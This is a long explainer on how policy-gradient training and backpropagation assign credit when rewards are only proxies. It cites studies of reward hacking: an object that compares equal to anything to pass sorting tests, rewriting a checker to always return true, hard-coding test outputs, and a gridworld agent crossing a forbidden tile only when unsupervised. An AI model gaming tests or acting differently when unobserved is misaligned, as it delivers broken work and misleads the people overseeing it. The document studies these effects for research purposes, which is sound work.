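# How gradient-based training assigns credit to parts of a network when the reward is only a proxy

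## Proxy rewards, credit assignment and the parts of a network

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of a system contributed to a result, and so how much each part should change. When developers train a large language model by reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and a program or a second model scores it. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is usually a proxy for something the developers want but cannot measure directly. When the two disagree, training still strengthens whatever raised the score.

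Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on programming problems and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. One of their examples asks for a list in ascending order. At training step 20, the model called Python's built-in sorting function, which solves the problem. At step 40, it submitted an object that Python treats as equal to anything it is compared with. The tests check whether the program's output equals the correct list, so the program passes without sorting anything.

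Both answers pass, and in both cases the algorithm computes an update from the score and changes the network. The score doesn't show what the update strengthened. After the honest answer, it may have been skill at sorting, a habit of using library functions, or only the tendency to write those exact words after that prompt. After the other answer, it may have been knowledge about Python comparisons or a much more general inclination to work on the test instead of the task.

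### The score and what it stands for

The *intended objective* is what the developers want, here a program that sorts any list. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses instead. Where an experiment can measure how well the intended objective is met, that score is the *true reward*.

A proxy reward for code can be very simple. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a half-page function that writes the model's program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 if they fail or if three seconds run out. How the program works has no effect on the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, since this kind of scoring rule maps many different behaviours to one value, and a valid proof may score the same as a fabricated one.

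*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which the proxy reward and the true reward are both exact. The model receives some numbers and a target and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once. For example, given 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, the expression 2 × 3 + 7 works. The model can edit two files, one with the problem and one with the check. The proxy reward is 1 if the check returns "true". The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, and the researchers kept it out of training. A model can earn the proxy reward by rewriting the check so that it always returns "true", or by changing the target to a number it can already reach. Scoring high on the proxy while failing the intended objective is *reward hacking*, and a behaviour or cue that earns the proxy reward without serving the objective is a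 *shortcut*.

Outside such an environment, it is harder to tell whether a program is a hack. Khalifa and colleagues warn that ordinary bugs can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, shows how common such bugs can be. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks with about three tests each, then examined the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed a much larger set of tests. About 48% had real bugs. Programs like these look like honest attempts, but training rewards them exactly as it would reward a deliberate trick.

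An answer can also look like reward hacking and earn no reward. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a hacking pattern, mostly hard-coded sample outputs, in 60 of 700 benchmark answers inspected from a trained model. Of these 60 answers, 59 failed every hidden test. A reward computed from those tests would have given the 59 answers nothing, because credit depends on whether the shortcut scores.

### From the score to the weights

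A network's *weights* are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. For a given prompt, they determine the probability of every possible answer. The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over actions or answers. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. In a single rollout, a coding agent may read files, write several drafts and run tests.

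Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the *loss*. In reinforcement learning, the loss is roughly the expected reward with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises the reward. The *gradient* is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. In the simplest version of training, each update moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the size of its entry. Policy-gradient methods define the loss so that updates raise the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to how well they scored, and backpropagation computes the gradient.

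### Credit over time and credit inside the network

The credit assignment problem is older than any of these methods. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, posed it for chess, checkers and computer programming, where success has a clear criterion but depends on a vast number of internal decisions. He asked whether, if a million decisions went into winning a game, each could take a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this worked only where the parts receiving credit are nearly independent of one another, and that systems built this way are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

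Minsky's cautionary example was a machine designed by Friedberg, which generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer, ran them, and used each success or failure to reinforce individual instructions at fixed places in memory. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed this partly on the search taking steps that were too small and partly on giving credit to single instructions. A program works because groups of instructions, such as subroutines, do a job together, and crediting instructions individually mostly misses those groups.

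Minsky's question covers two problems that later researchers separated. Sutton's doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addresses one of them, and Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* defines both. Temporal credit assignment divides credit for an outcome among the actions that led to it. Structural credit assignment divides credit for an action among the internal structures or decisions that could have produced it. For the always-equal object, the temporal problem concerns the steps of the attempt: reading the problem, thinking about how the tests compare results, writing the class, and submitting it. The structural problem concerns whatever in the network made the model write that class.

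The main obstacle to assigning credit over time is that feedback comes late and carries little information about causes. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this makes it hard to tell lucky outcomes from those caused by informed decisions. The problem is acute for language models. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out that training an agent usually starts from a single outcome at the end, yet the update has to reach every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model wrote. Researchers have proposed many ways to divide credit more finely, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) sorts them by the unit that receives credit: a token, a reasoning step, a whole turn, or one of several cooperating agents.

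Training can reinforce the right behaviour even when it assigns credit coarsely. One task in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) required default parameter values to work in both named and anonymous functions. Before training, the model wrote code that handled only the anonymous form, tested only that form, and failed the hidden tests. After training, it started from the specification's named-function example, then tried variants that might prove its reading wrong. The paper suggests that when the model tested the actual requirement, it caught more of its own errors and scored higher than in other attempts at the same task, so training credited the testing along with the fix. This is a reasonable inference from the model's behaviour before and after training. Training would also credit useless or harmful steps in a successful attempt in the same way.

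A system can credit the wrong parts even when the overall score is sound. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, in which small rules passed on some of the reward from good outputs to other rules that had helped them. Rules that activated useful rules accumulated reward without contributing anything themselves, and the designers found this hard to prevent. Backpropagation replaced such schemes with a principled way to compute a separate figure for each weight from one overall score.

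### Four kinds of component

Having a figure for each weight is not enough to answer the question about the sorting task. One can attribute a change to four kinds of network parts, called *components*.

The smallest part of a network is a single weight. A direction in weight space specifies a change to many weights together, each by a set amount, and every update is such a direction. An internal feature is a pattern of activity that correlates with some property of the input or the answer, such as a proposed program being wrong. A circuit is a group of connected features and weights that carries out a computation. A behaviour is something the policy tends to do across prompts, such as submitting objects that compare as equal to everything. These require different measurements, and a finding about one does not automatically apply to the others.

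One reason is that the same behaviour can have different causes. In the example from Beigi and colleagues, the model submits the always-equal object at steps 40, 80 and 140. At step 40, its written reasoning treats the trick as a correct solution. At step 80, it is unsure whether the trick counts. By step 140, it writes that the trick does not solve the problem but will pass the tests. The submitted programs alone would not have shown this change.

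A model can also stop showing a behaviour while keeping the capacity for it. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on complete tests, visible hacking fell (to 3% of attempts, as cited by Zhang). But direct questions still revealed the model's ability to spot and exploit gaps in the tests, and hacking quickly came back when they restored the flawed reward. They also found directions in the network's activity that tracked this ability. Removing those directions (*ablation*) reduced hacking and largely preserved coding accuracy. This is decent evidence that the directions help cause the hacking, but it doesn't show which weights training changed to produce them.

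Zhang compared a model rewarded by weak tests with an identical model rewarded by stronger ones. On tasks held out of training, the model rewarded by the weak tests ended only 0.20 percentage points behind the other. The amount of reward it collected for programs that pass the weak tests but fail the stronger ones stayed level over 400 steps. Zhang does not rule out changes in the weights too small to show in behaviour. Other researchers had found that certain activity directions hardly move during reinforcement learning, but Zhang objects that this does not establish whether the untrained model was already producing the exploits. Zhang sampled the untrained models and found that they already produced the same wrong outputs.

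What training is said to strengthen in a model's behaviour depends partly on how broadly that behaviour is described. Khalifa and colleagues trained one model first on example solutions, about 1.2% of which were hacks, and then by reinforcement learning. Almost all of its hacks on the arithmetic task involved rewriting the check. They then tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems on which it had not trained. Among its answers that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 0.03 before any of this training to 0.38 after it, and these hacks hard-coded values from the tests. The strengthened behaviour carried over to HumanEval if it is described as "satisfies the check by whatever means are available", but not if it is described as "rewrites the test file". Khalifa and colleagues favour the broader description, and the transfer is some evidence for it.

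### What a gradient measures

A gradient measures how much the training signal would change if a weight moved slightly from its current value. It does not show which part of the network caused a success, or whether the success was one the developers intended.

The gradient measures how sensitive the training signal is to a small change in each weight, which can differ from how much of the signal would be lost without that weight. In a toy network with two weights, *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, let the training signal be their product, 1. Setting either weight to zero reduces the signal to zero, so by that test the two are equally responsible for it. But the gradient entry for *a* is 0.1 and the entry for *b* is 10, because each entry equals the other weight. The update therefore moves *b* a hundred times as far as *a*. In larger networks, a part can be indispensable and still have a gradient entry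 near zero if the output has levelled off, so that small changes to the part barely affect it.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training changes the probability of whole answers in a simplified policy. In this policy, the change for each answer depends on how its reward compares with the average, how probable it already is, and the features it shares with other answers. An answer can therefore become more probable because a similar one scored well.

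The calculation that assigns credit does not use the intention behind the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training against a fixed automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Training maximises the total probability of accepted answers, however that total divides between right and wrong. The paper proves that a complete log of the training run, with every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and gradient, would have the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, because correctness plays no part in producing the log. A monitor that uses only the log therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

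The proof concerns monitors that have no information about correctness beyond the training record. A programmer who reads the always-equal class will spot the trick because they know what sorting means, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. Moya and colleagues propose adding the same kind of outside knowledge through audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct.

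## How one reward is spread over the steps of an answer

An answer to a coding problem may be thousands of tokens long, but the tests return one number for the whole answer. Policy-gradient methods turn this number into an adjustment for every token. REINFORCE is the simplest of these methods, and the algorithms developers now use on language models are refinements of it.

### The policy gradient

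Write *x* for a prompt, *y* for an answer, π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the policy gives that answer, and R(*y*) for its proxy reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward *J*, which is the average reward of all possible answers weighted by their probabilities:

*J* = Σ π(*y*|*x*) R(*y*)

The network's weights determine π but have no effect on R. Training can make the model write the always-equal object more or less often, but the tests score that object the same way throughout. The gradient of *J* is therefore Σ R(*y*) ∇π(*y*|*x*), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible answers. REINFORCE gets around the problem with a rule from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy itself produces:

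∇*J* = average over sampled *y* of R(*y*) ∇log π(*y*|*x*)

The algorithm samples answers, finds the direction in weight space that would make each one more likely, and multiplies that direction by the answer's proxy reward, which affects the update only as this multiplier.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is a sum. The update for an answer is therefore a sum of one term per token, each multiplied by the same R. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that with one reward at the end, treating the whole answer as a single action gives the same update as treating each token as a separate action. The updates differ only if some rewards arrive along the way, because each token's multiplier can then leave out earlier rewards, which that token could not have influenced.

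These updates are noisy. Jang calculates that their variance can grow with the square of the answer's length in the worst case, when the terms for different tokens tend to vary together.

### Baselines, clipping and groups

The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward. The result is the *advantage*, which is positive for answers that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard proof that this leaves the average update unchanged. A baseline B that does not depend on the sampled token adds B × Σ π ∇log π to the average. This equals B × ∇Σπ, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. Since a baseline does not change what training favours on average, it cannot correct a bad proxy.

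Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds a limit on how far one batch of answers can move the policy. It multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. PPO clips this ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, or one with a negative advantage 20% less probable, the objective gives no further push in that direction from that batch. The limit is the same whether the answer used a shortcut or solved the task honestly.

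PPO normally takes its baseline from a second network, the value network, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. This gives each token its own advantage, but the value network is expensive to train, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes how hard it is to get reliable predictions over thousands of tokens. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, does without it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage from the group's rewards:

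advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer receives this same number. A baseline must not depend on the answer being scored, yet the group mean includes that answer's reward. Liu and colleagues point out that subtracting the group mean is the same, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the mean reward of the other answers in the group, which does not depend on the answer being scored. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8.

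### Eight answers to one prompt

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the sorting task and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

Suppose one of the two passing answers sorts the list and the other submits the always-equal object. Every token in both answers gets +1.73, including the comments, variable names and any false starts in the answer that sorts the list. A failing answer with a sound algorithm and one typo gets −0.58 on every token, including those of the algorithm.

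The shortcut also changes the credit that the other answers receive. If the tests had caught it, only one answer in eight would have passed, with these results:

| Answer | Advantage when the trick passes | Advantage if the tests catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Always-equal object | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Each of the six failures | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The honest solution loses about a third of its advantage because an answer that uses a shortcut now passes too. If the shortcut were the only answer to pass, it would get +2.65, as in the third column. A shortcut therefore gets its largest advantage per answer when it is rare, although its average gain also depends on how often the policy samples it. If all eight answers use the shortcut and pass, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update.

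Graded rewards change the advantages, but perhaps not how much a model ends up hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares giving full reward only when an answer passes every test with giving reward according to the share of tests it passes. Under the graded reward, the first 50 hacks in a run had a lower average advantage, probably because partial credit raised the mean reward. The sharp rise in hacking came slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the final level of hacking was almost the same.

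### Biases that come from the algorithm

GRPO's standard objective also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, regardless of the reward. A failing answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore receives −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this biases the policy toward longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. In the sorting task, this could favour the shortcut. If the always-equal object takes 50 tokens and the honest solution takes 200, each token of the shortcut receives four times as much credit for the same advantage. Liu and colleagues found the same division by answer length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the published PPO objective does not include it.

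Dividing by the standard deviation also biases training by giving extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves or almost always fails, because rewards on those prompts vary little. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with each version, using the same reward for correct final answers. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. Researchers had often read growing answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason at length, but this experiment suggests that part of the growth came from GRPO's formula. Because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

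Researchers disagree about how much the length bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole answers. This clipping leaves right answers dominating the update, so answers get shorter. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right, which fits the account by Liu and colleagues.

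Removing the divisions also has drawbacks. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates have higher variance. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch is another common option, but *How Much, Then Where* points out that an action's total influence then grows with its token count, so two actions with equal credit can affect training very differently just because one is longer.

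### Methods for finer credit

Giving every token the same advantage works tolerably well for a single answer but is very crude for agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt fails, one wrong command near the start receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct commands after it.

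One remedy is to estimate how promising the attempt looked at each point. According to the survey, VinePPO stops at an intermediate token, samples several continuations from there, and averages their rewards. The token's advantage is the final reward minus this average. If most continuations would have succeeded anyway, the token gets little credit. The survey reports that VinePPO beat PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, but it had to generate many extra continuations. SPRO, a related method that needs less computation, removes a reasoning step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. Training with SPRO was reportedly 3.4 times as efficient as with GRPO.

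A *process reward model* scores each step directly. In the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the model estimates the probability that a step is correct, and the step's reward is the logarithm of that estimate. People can label the training examples, but this is expensive. The survey describes Math-Shepherd, an automatic alternative that samples continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

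*VETTA* (2026) gives an example of fine-grained credit in a successful attempt. An agent in a simulated household had to look at a book under a desk lamp. It walked to the desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp, and these turns received advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. The method then adjusted the advantages of individual tokens up or down from their turn's value. In the last action, the word "desklamp" gained 0.42, for a total of 2.30. In the pickup action, the word "from" lost 0.70. The adjustments average zero over each full response, so they move credit within a turn without changing its average.

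None of these scores necessarily measures what caused the success. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) try to measure this by simulating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their method takes a completed attempt, replaces some of its actions with ones that a baseline policy would choose, and simulates the result. It reuses the same chance events wherever the simulated attempt matches the real one, so luck mostly cancels out of the comparison. An action's credit is its *Shapley value*, a quantity from game theory. Here it is the average difference that replacing the action makes to the outcome, taken over the different sets of other actions that could be replaced along with it. The credits add up to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome with every action replaced.

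Li and colleagues tested the method on small artificial tasks without language models. In one 100-step task, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to a branch where a coin flip decides it. Without added noise, several older methods did as well or better. With moderate noise in the rewards, the new method beat all of them, and REINFORCE and PPO failed. In another task, one wrong action ends the attempt with a small immediate reward, and a long chain of correct actions earns a larger one. The new method, combined with a scheme for replaying important parts of past attempts, was the only one that still worked well beyond chains of ten steps. It needed fewer attempts on this task but at least as much total simulation.

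How credit is spread also depends on the baseline policy. In a task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, comparing the agent with random behaviour spread the credit almost evenly over the steps. When the baseline policy could already navigate, walking to the goal after the door was open no longer received credit.

Such comparisons require restarting an attempt from the same state, which developers may be unable to do when an agent works with outside tools. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives a small proof of what can go wrong without restarts. If something hidden determines the action and the recorded reward is always the same, the data are consistent both with the action helping and with it hurting. More data of the same kind can't establish even whether the action should get positive or negative credit.

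Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, use the network's own activity to assign credit instead of simulated alternatives. They separate the signal about success, the rule that carries it back to earlier tokens, and the update that follows. PPO's usual rule weakens the signal by a fixed factor for every token it crosses. Their algorithm, CompPO, varies the factor according to *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Where attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens, more of the signal passes back. Shi and colleagues claim only that the shape of attention is a useful guide, not that it shows which token caused the success.

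A four-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with CompPO averaged 61.4% accuracy on 500 held-out problems over five runs, compared with 53.8% with GRPO. Randomly shuffling the factors among tokens lowered CompPO's result to 58.7%, so some of the gain came from matching credit to particular positions. On seven other benchmarks, CompPO's advantage over GRPO was 4.3 percentage points. It fell to 1.5 points in a single run where GRPO used eight answers for each of eight prompts instead of four for each of four. More samples may therefore provide part of the benefit of finer credit assignment.

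### Whether finer credit corrects a wrong proxy

Most of these methods divide up the same score more accurately, so if a shortcut earns a high score, they should also locate the shortcut more accurately. In the sorting task, suppose VinePPO samples eight continuations from the prompt alone and two pass, which gives a value of 0.25. The model then commits to submitting an object that compares equal to everything, and all eight continuations from that point pass, which raises the value to 1. The tokens that commit the model to the trick can receive up to +0.75, and the routine code that follows receives no credit, whereas GRPO would have spread the credit over the whole answer.

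Li and colleagues prove that replacing the original reward with their Shapley credits preserves both the average policy-gradient update and the best policy. This guarantee is useful when the reward is right, but it also implies that any flaw in a proxy reward survives, and faster learning may lead the policy to exploit that flaw sooner. CompPO also leaves the reward unchanged.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) test this directly in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid environments from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. Some environments have an observed reward, which serves as the proxy, and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a forbidden tile. The hidden reward always penalises crossing it, but the observed reward does so only when a supervisor is present.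 In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

Before training, models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored near the bottom on both rewards. GRPO then raised the observed reward much more than the hidden one. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about +40 on the observed reward and +25 on the hidden reward. That run stopped before training had fully settled. In Boat Race, the two largest models earned an observed reward of about 22 by going back and forth, but their hidden reward was near zero.

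To test whether coarse credit was the cause, Çağatan and Zhao replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. They did this in Absent Supervisor and in Island Navigation, where the agent must reach a goal without entering the water. In both environments, training settled on the same behaviour as it had with GRPO. They conclude that the models never tried the safe route, so GiGPO's finer credit had no good behaviour to reinforce.

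This must be at least part of the explanation in Island Navigation, because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. Smaller models there learned to walk into the water because ending an attempt quickly drew a smaller penalty than wandering, and GRPO credits the least bad attempt in a group.

In Absent Supervisor, the proxy also favors the forbidden shortcut. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe detour, so even a model that tried both would get more credit for the shortcut. Consistent with this, a model prompted to explore did so more at first but still settled on the shortcut after finding it. Boat Race has a similar problem. A much larger model that completed laps without this training earned a hidden reward of 48 but an observed reward of only 24, compared with 22 for going back and forth, so even exact credit for the observed reward would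 favor laps only slightly.

Finer-grained credit can help with a wrong proxy if it adds new evidence about the intended objective. The audits that Moya and colleagues propose would add such evidence, and people who label reasoning steps can also supply it. Math-Shepherd's automatic labels would not add any if they relied on the same tests, because continuations from a step that uses the always-equal trick would still pass those tests.

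A process reward is also a proxy, and models can exploit it. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training with a reward that was 40% average step score and 60% overall verdict. The reward rose steadily, and so did the number of steps. When another version divided the step scores by the number of steps, the model collapsed to single-step solutions. The survey describes PURE, a proposed defence that values a partial solution by its worst future step instead of the sum of its future steps, so that a model cannot make up for a bad step by adding many safe ones.

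In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the process reward depended on how closely a model's critiques matched human critiques. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

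## How backpropagation divides credit among the weights

Policy-gradient methods give each token a multiplier. Backpropagation uses these multipliers to work out how to change each weight, applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network's layers. Each layer contains many *units*. A unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple function to produce its *activity*. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The top layer produces a score called a *logit* for every possible next token, and raising a token's logit raises its probability.

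### The rule for one layer

Suppose the model wrote a token to which it had given probability *p*, and the token's advantage is A. Raising that token's logit slightly would raise the training objective at a rate of A(1 − *p*). Such a rate is an *error signal*, and backpropagation computes one for every unit. A weight's gradient is then the product of two numbers:

gradient = activity entering the weight × error signal of the unit it feeds

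Backpropagation computes each weight's gradient by multiplying the receiving unit's error signal by the activity arriving through that weight. This is the gradient of the expected reward, so the update adds it to the weights. If a unit has an error signal of 0.3 and receives activities of 1, 0 and 4, its three incoming weights get gradients of 0.3, 0 and 1.2.

To compute a unit's error signal, backpropagation starts from the error signals of the units it feeds in the layer above. It multiplies each of those signals by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the lower unit's activation function. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives this product for a two-layer network, where the slope either passes or blocks the error signal. The weights leading into an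 inactive unit get no credit because its error signal is zero, and the weights leading out of it get none because its activity is zero.

Under this rule, the gradient for a weight does not depend on what the incoming activity represents. In the sorting task, one internal feature might represent the order of the list and another the way the tests compare results. If both feed the same unit and the second is three times as active, the gradient for its weight is three times as large.

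A language model uses the same weights at every token, so a weight's total gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a batch, and some contributions cancel. In the group of eight answers where two passed, a feature equally active in all eight receives 2 × 1.73 from the passing answers and 6 × −0.58 from the failing ones, which sum to about zero if the error signals are otherwise alike. Net credit therefore goes mostly to features that were more active in answers that scored well. This filters out a lot of irrelevant activity, but answers that use the always-equal object also score well, so the features associated with it still receive credit.

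### A policy with two cues

A policy with only two weights shows how the rule divides credit between an intended cue and a shortcut. The policy either acts or does nothing, and it acts with probability

π = sigmoid(*w*ₐ*x*ₐ + *w*ₛ*x*ₛ)

The sigmoid function turns a logit into a probability, and a logit of 0 gives 0.5. The intended cue is *x*ₐ = 1 and the shortcut cue is *x*ₛ = 2. Both weights start at 0. The proxy reward is 1 for acting and 0 for doing nothing, so the expected reward equals π, the probability of acting.

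When the policy acts, the error signal is 1 − π = 0.5, so the update is 0.5 for the intended weight and 1.0 for the shortcut weight. When it does nothing, the reward is 0 and there is no update. The policy acts half the time, so the average gradients are 0.25 and 0.50.

After one average step of size 1, the weights are 0.25 and 0.50. The logit is 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 2 = 1.25, and the expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.78. The shortcut supplies 1.00 of the 1.25, or 80%, although its cue is only twice as large as the other. A cue's size scales both the gradient for its weight and the effect of that weight on the logit, so the two contributions are in the ratio of the squared cue sizes, 4 to 1.

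Testing the policy with one cue at a time reveals how training split the credit, which can't be seen from its behavior when both cues are present. The policy acts with probability 0.56 when only the intended cue is present and 0.73 when only the shortcut is present.

The gradients predict a rise of 0.31, slightly more than the actual 0.28, because the slope flattens as π grows. Slopes also change over a training run, so loss change allocation, which divides the run's total change in loss among the weights, has to add up many small steps.

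### What the optimiser changes

The *optimiser* is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes most optimisers in a single form:

Δθ = **M f** + **b** + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, **f** is usually the gradient, **M** rescales it, **b** includes momentum, and ξ is random noise. Plain gradient descent multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same number, which gives the 80% split.

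Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's update separately. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step both averages contain a single gradient, so the division leaves only its sign, as Vasudeva and colleagues point out, and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. In the two-cue policy, the shortcut's share of the logit falls to two thirds. The table compares the two rules, with Adam's step size chosen to reach the same logit.

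| After one step | Gradient descent | Adam-like step |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weight | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Shortcut weight | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Shortcut's share of the logit | 80% | 67% |
| Probability of acting, both cues | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Probability of acting, intended cue only | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Probability of acting, shortcut only | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The reward, the data and the final score are the same in both columns, yet the policies behave differently once a cue is missing.

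Momentum adds a running average of past updates to the current one. In this example it doesn't change how credit is split, because the two gradients are always in the same ratio. In ordinary training, each step also carries credit from earlier batches. Weight decay shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step, so connections that training no longer reinforces slowly fade. It doesn't remove the shortcut's advantage, because reaching a logit of 1.25 takes a weight of 0.625 through the shortcut alone but 1.25 through the intended cue alone, and decay subtracts more from larger weights. Gradient clipping, which is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios, scales the whole gradient down when it exceeds a set length. This limits the influence of an unusual batch without changing how that batch's credit is divided among the weights.

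Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, works on whole matrices of weights. A matrix's gradient is a sum of separate patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and some patterns are much stronger than others. Muon gives them all the same strength. The two-cue policy has only one output, so its gradient has only one pattern and Muon would leave the 80% split unchanged. In larger networks, equalising the patterns can have a considerable effect.

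Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits from MNIST. They added one bright pixel to each training image, and its position revealed the digit. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates the gradient from small batches) relied mostly on the digit's shape, while those trained with the Muon optimizer relied mostly on the pixel. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD did worse than Muon. SGD concentrates on the strongest pattern first, which helps only when that pattern is the intended one.

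In another of their experiments, small networks built like language models learned to count in a circle from 1 to 8 with various step sizes, forwards and backwards. The network trained with SGD handled a backward step of two, which it had never seen, nearly as well as the forward step of two it had practised. The network trained with Muon did poorly on the backward step. The SGD network did most of the computation in one attention head (a layer has several, working in parallel), while the Muon network spread it more evenly over two. The optimiser therefore affected which components learned the task as well as how fast they learned it. These are toy networks, though, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD.

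### Gradient starvation

The shortcut in the two-cue policy also slows the growth of the intended weight. At the second step, the intended weight's gradient is 0.173. Without the shortcut it would have been 0.246, because the policy would have been acting only 56% of the time, leaving more reward to gain. Both weights are updated from the same error signal, which shrinks as the policy earns more reward, whichever cue is responsible. When π reaches 0.99, the intended weight's gradient is 0.0099. The policy would then act with probability 0.71 given only the intended cue and 0.98 given only the shortcut.

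*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* and demonstrated it with pictures of cats and dogs, after making all the dogs brighter and all the cats darker. The network learned to classify the pictures by brightness alone.

A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), proves a version of the claim. If two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two features, two classes, and very wide networks whose output is nearly linear in their weights. The paper also reports an experiment with a small network trained on points in a plane, where the classes differed in both directions. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal direction was enough to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical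 one. Longer training, weight decay and Adam did not change this.

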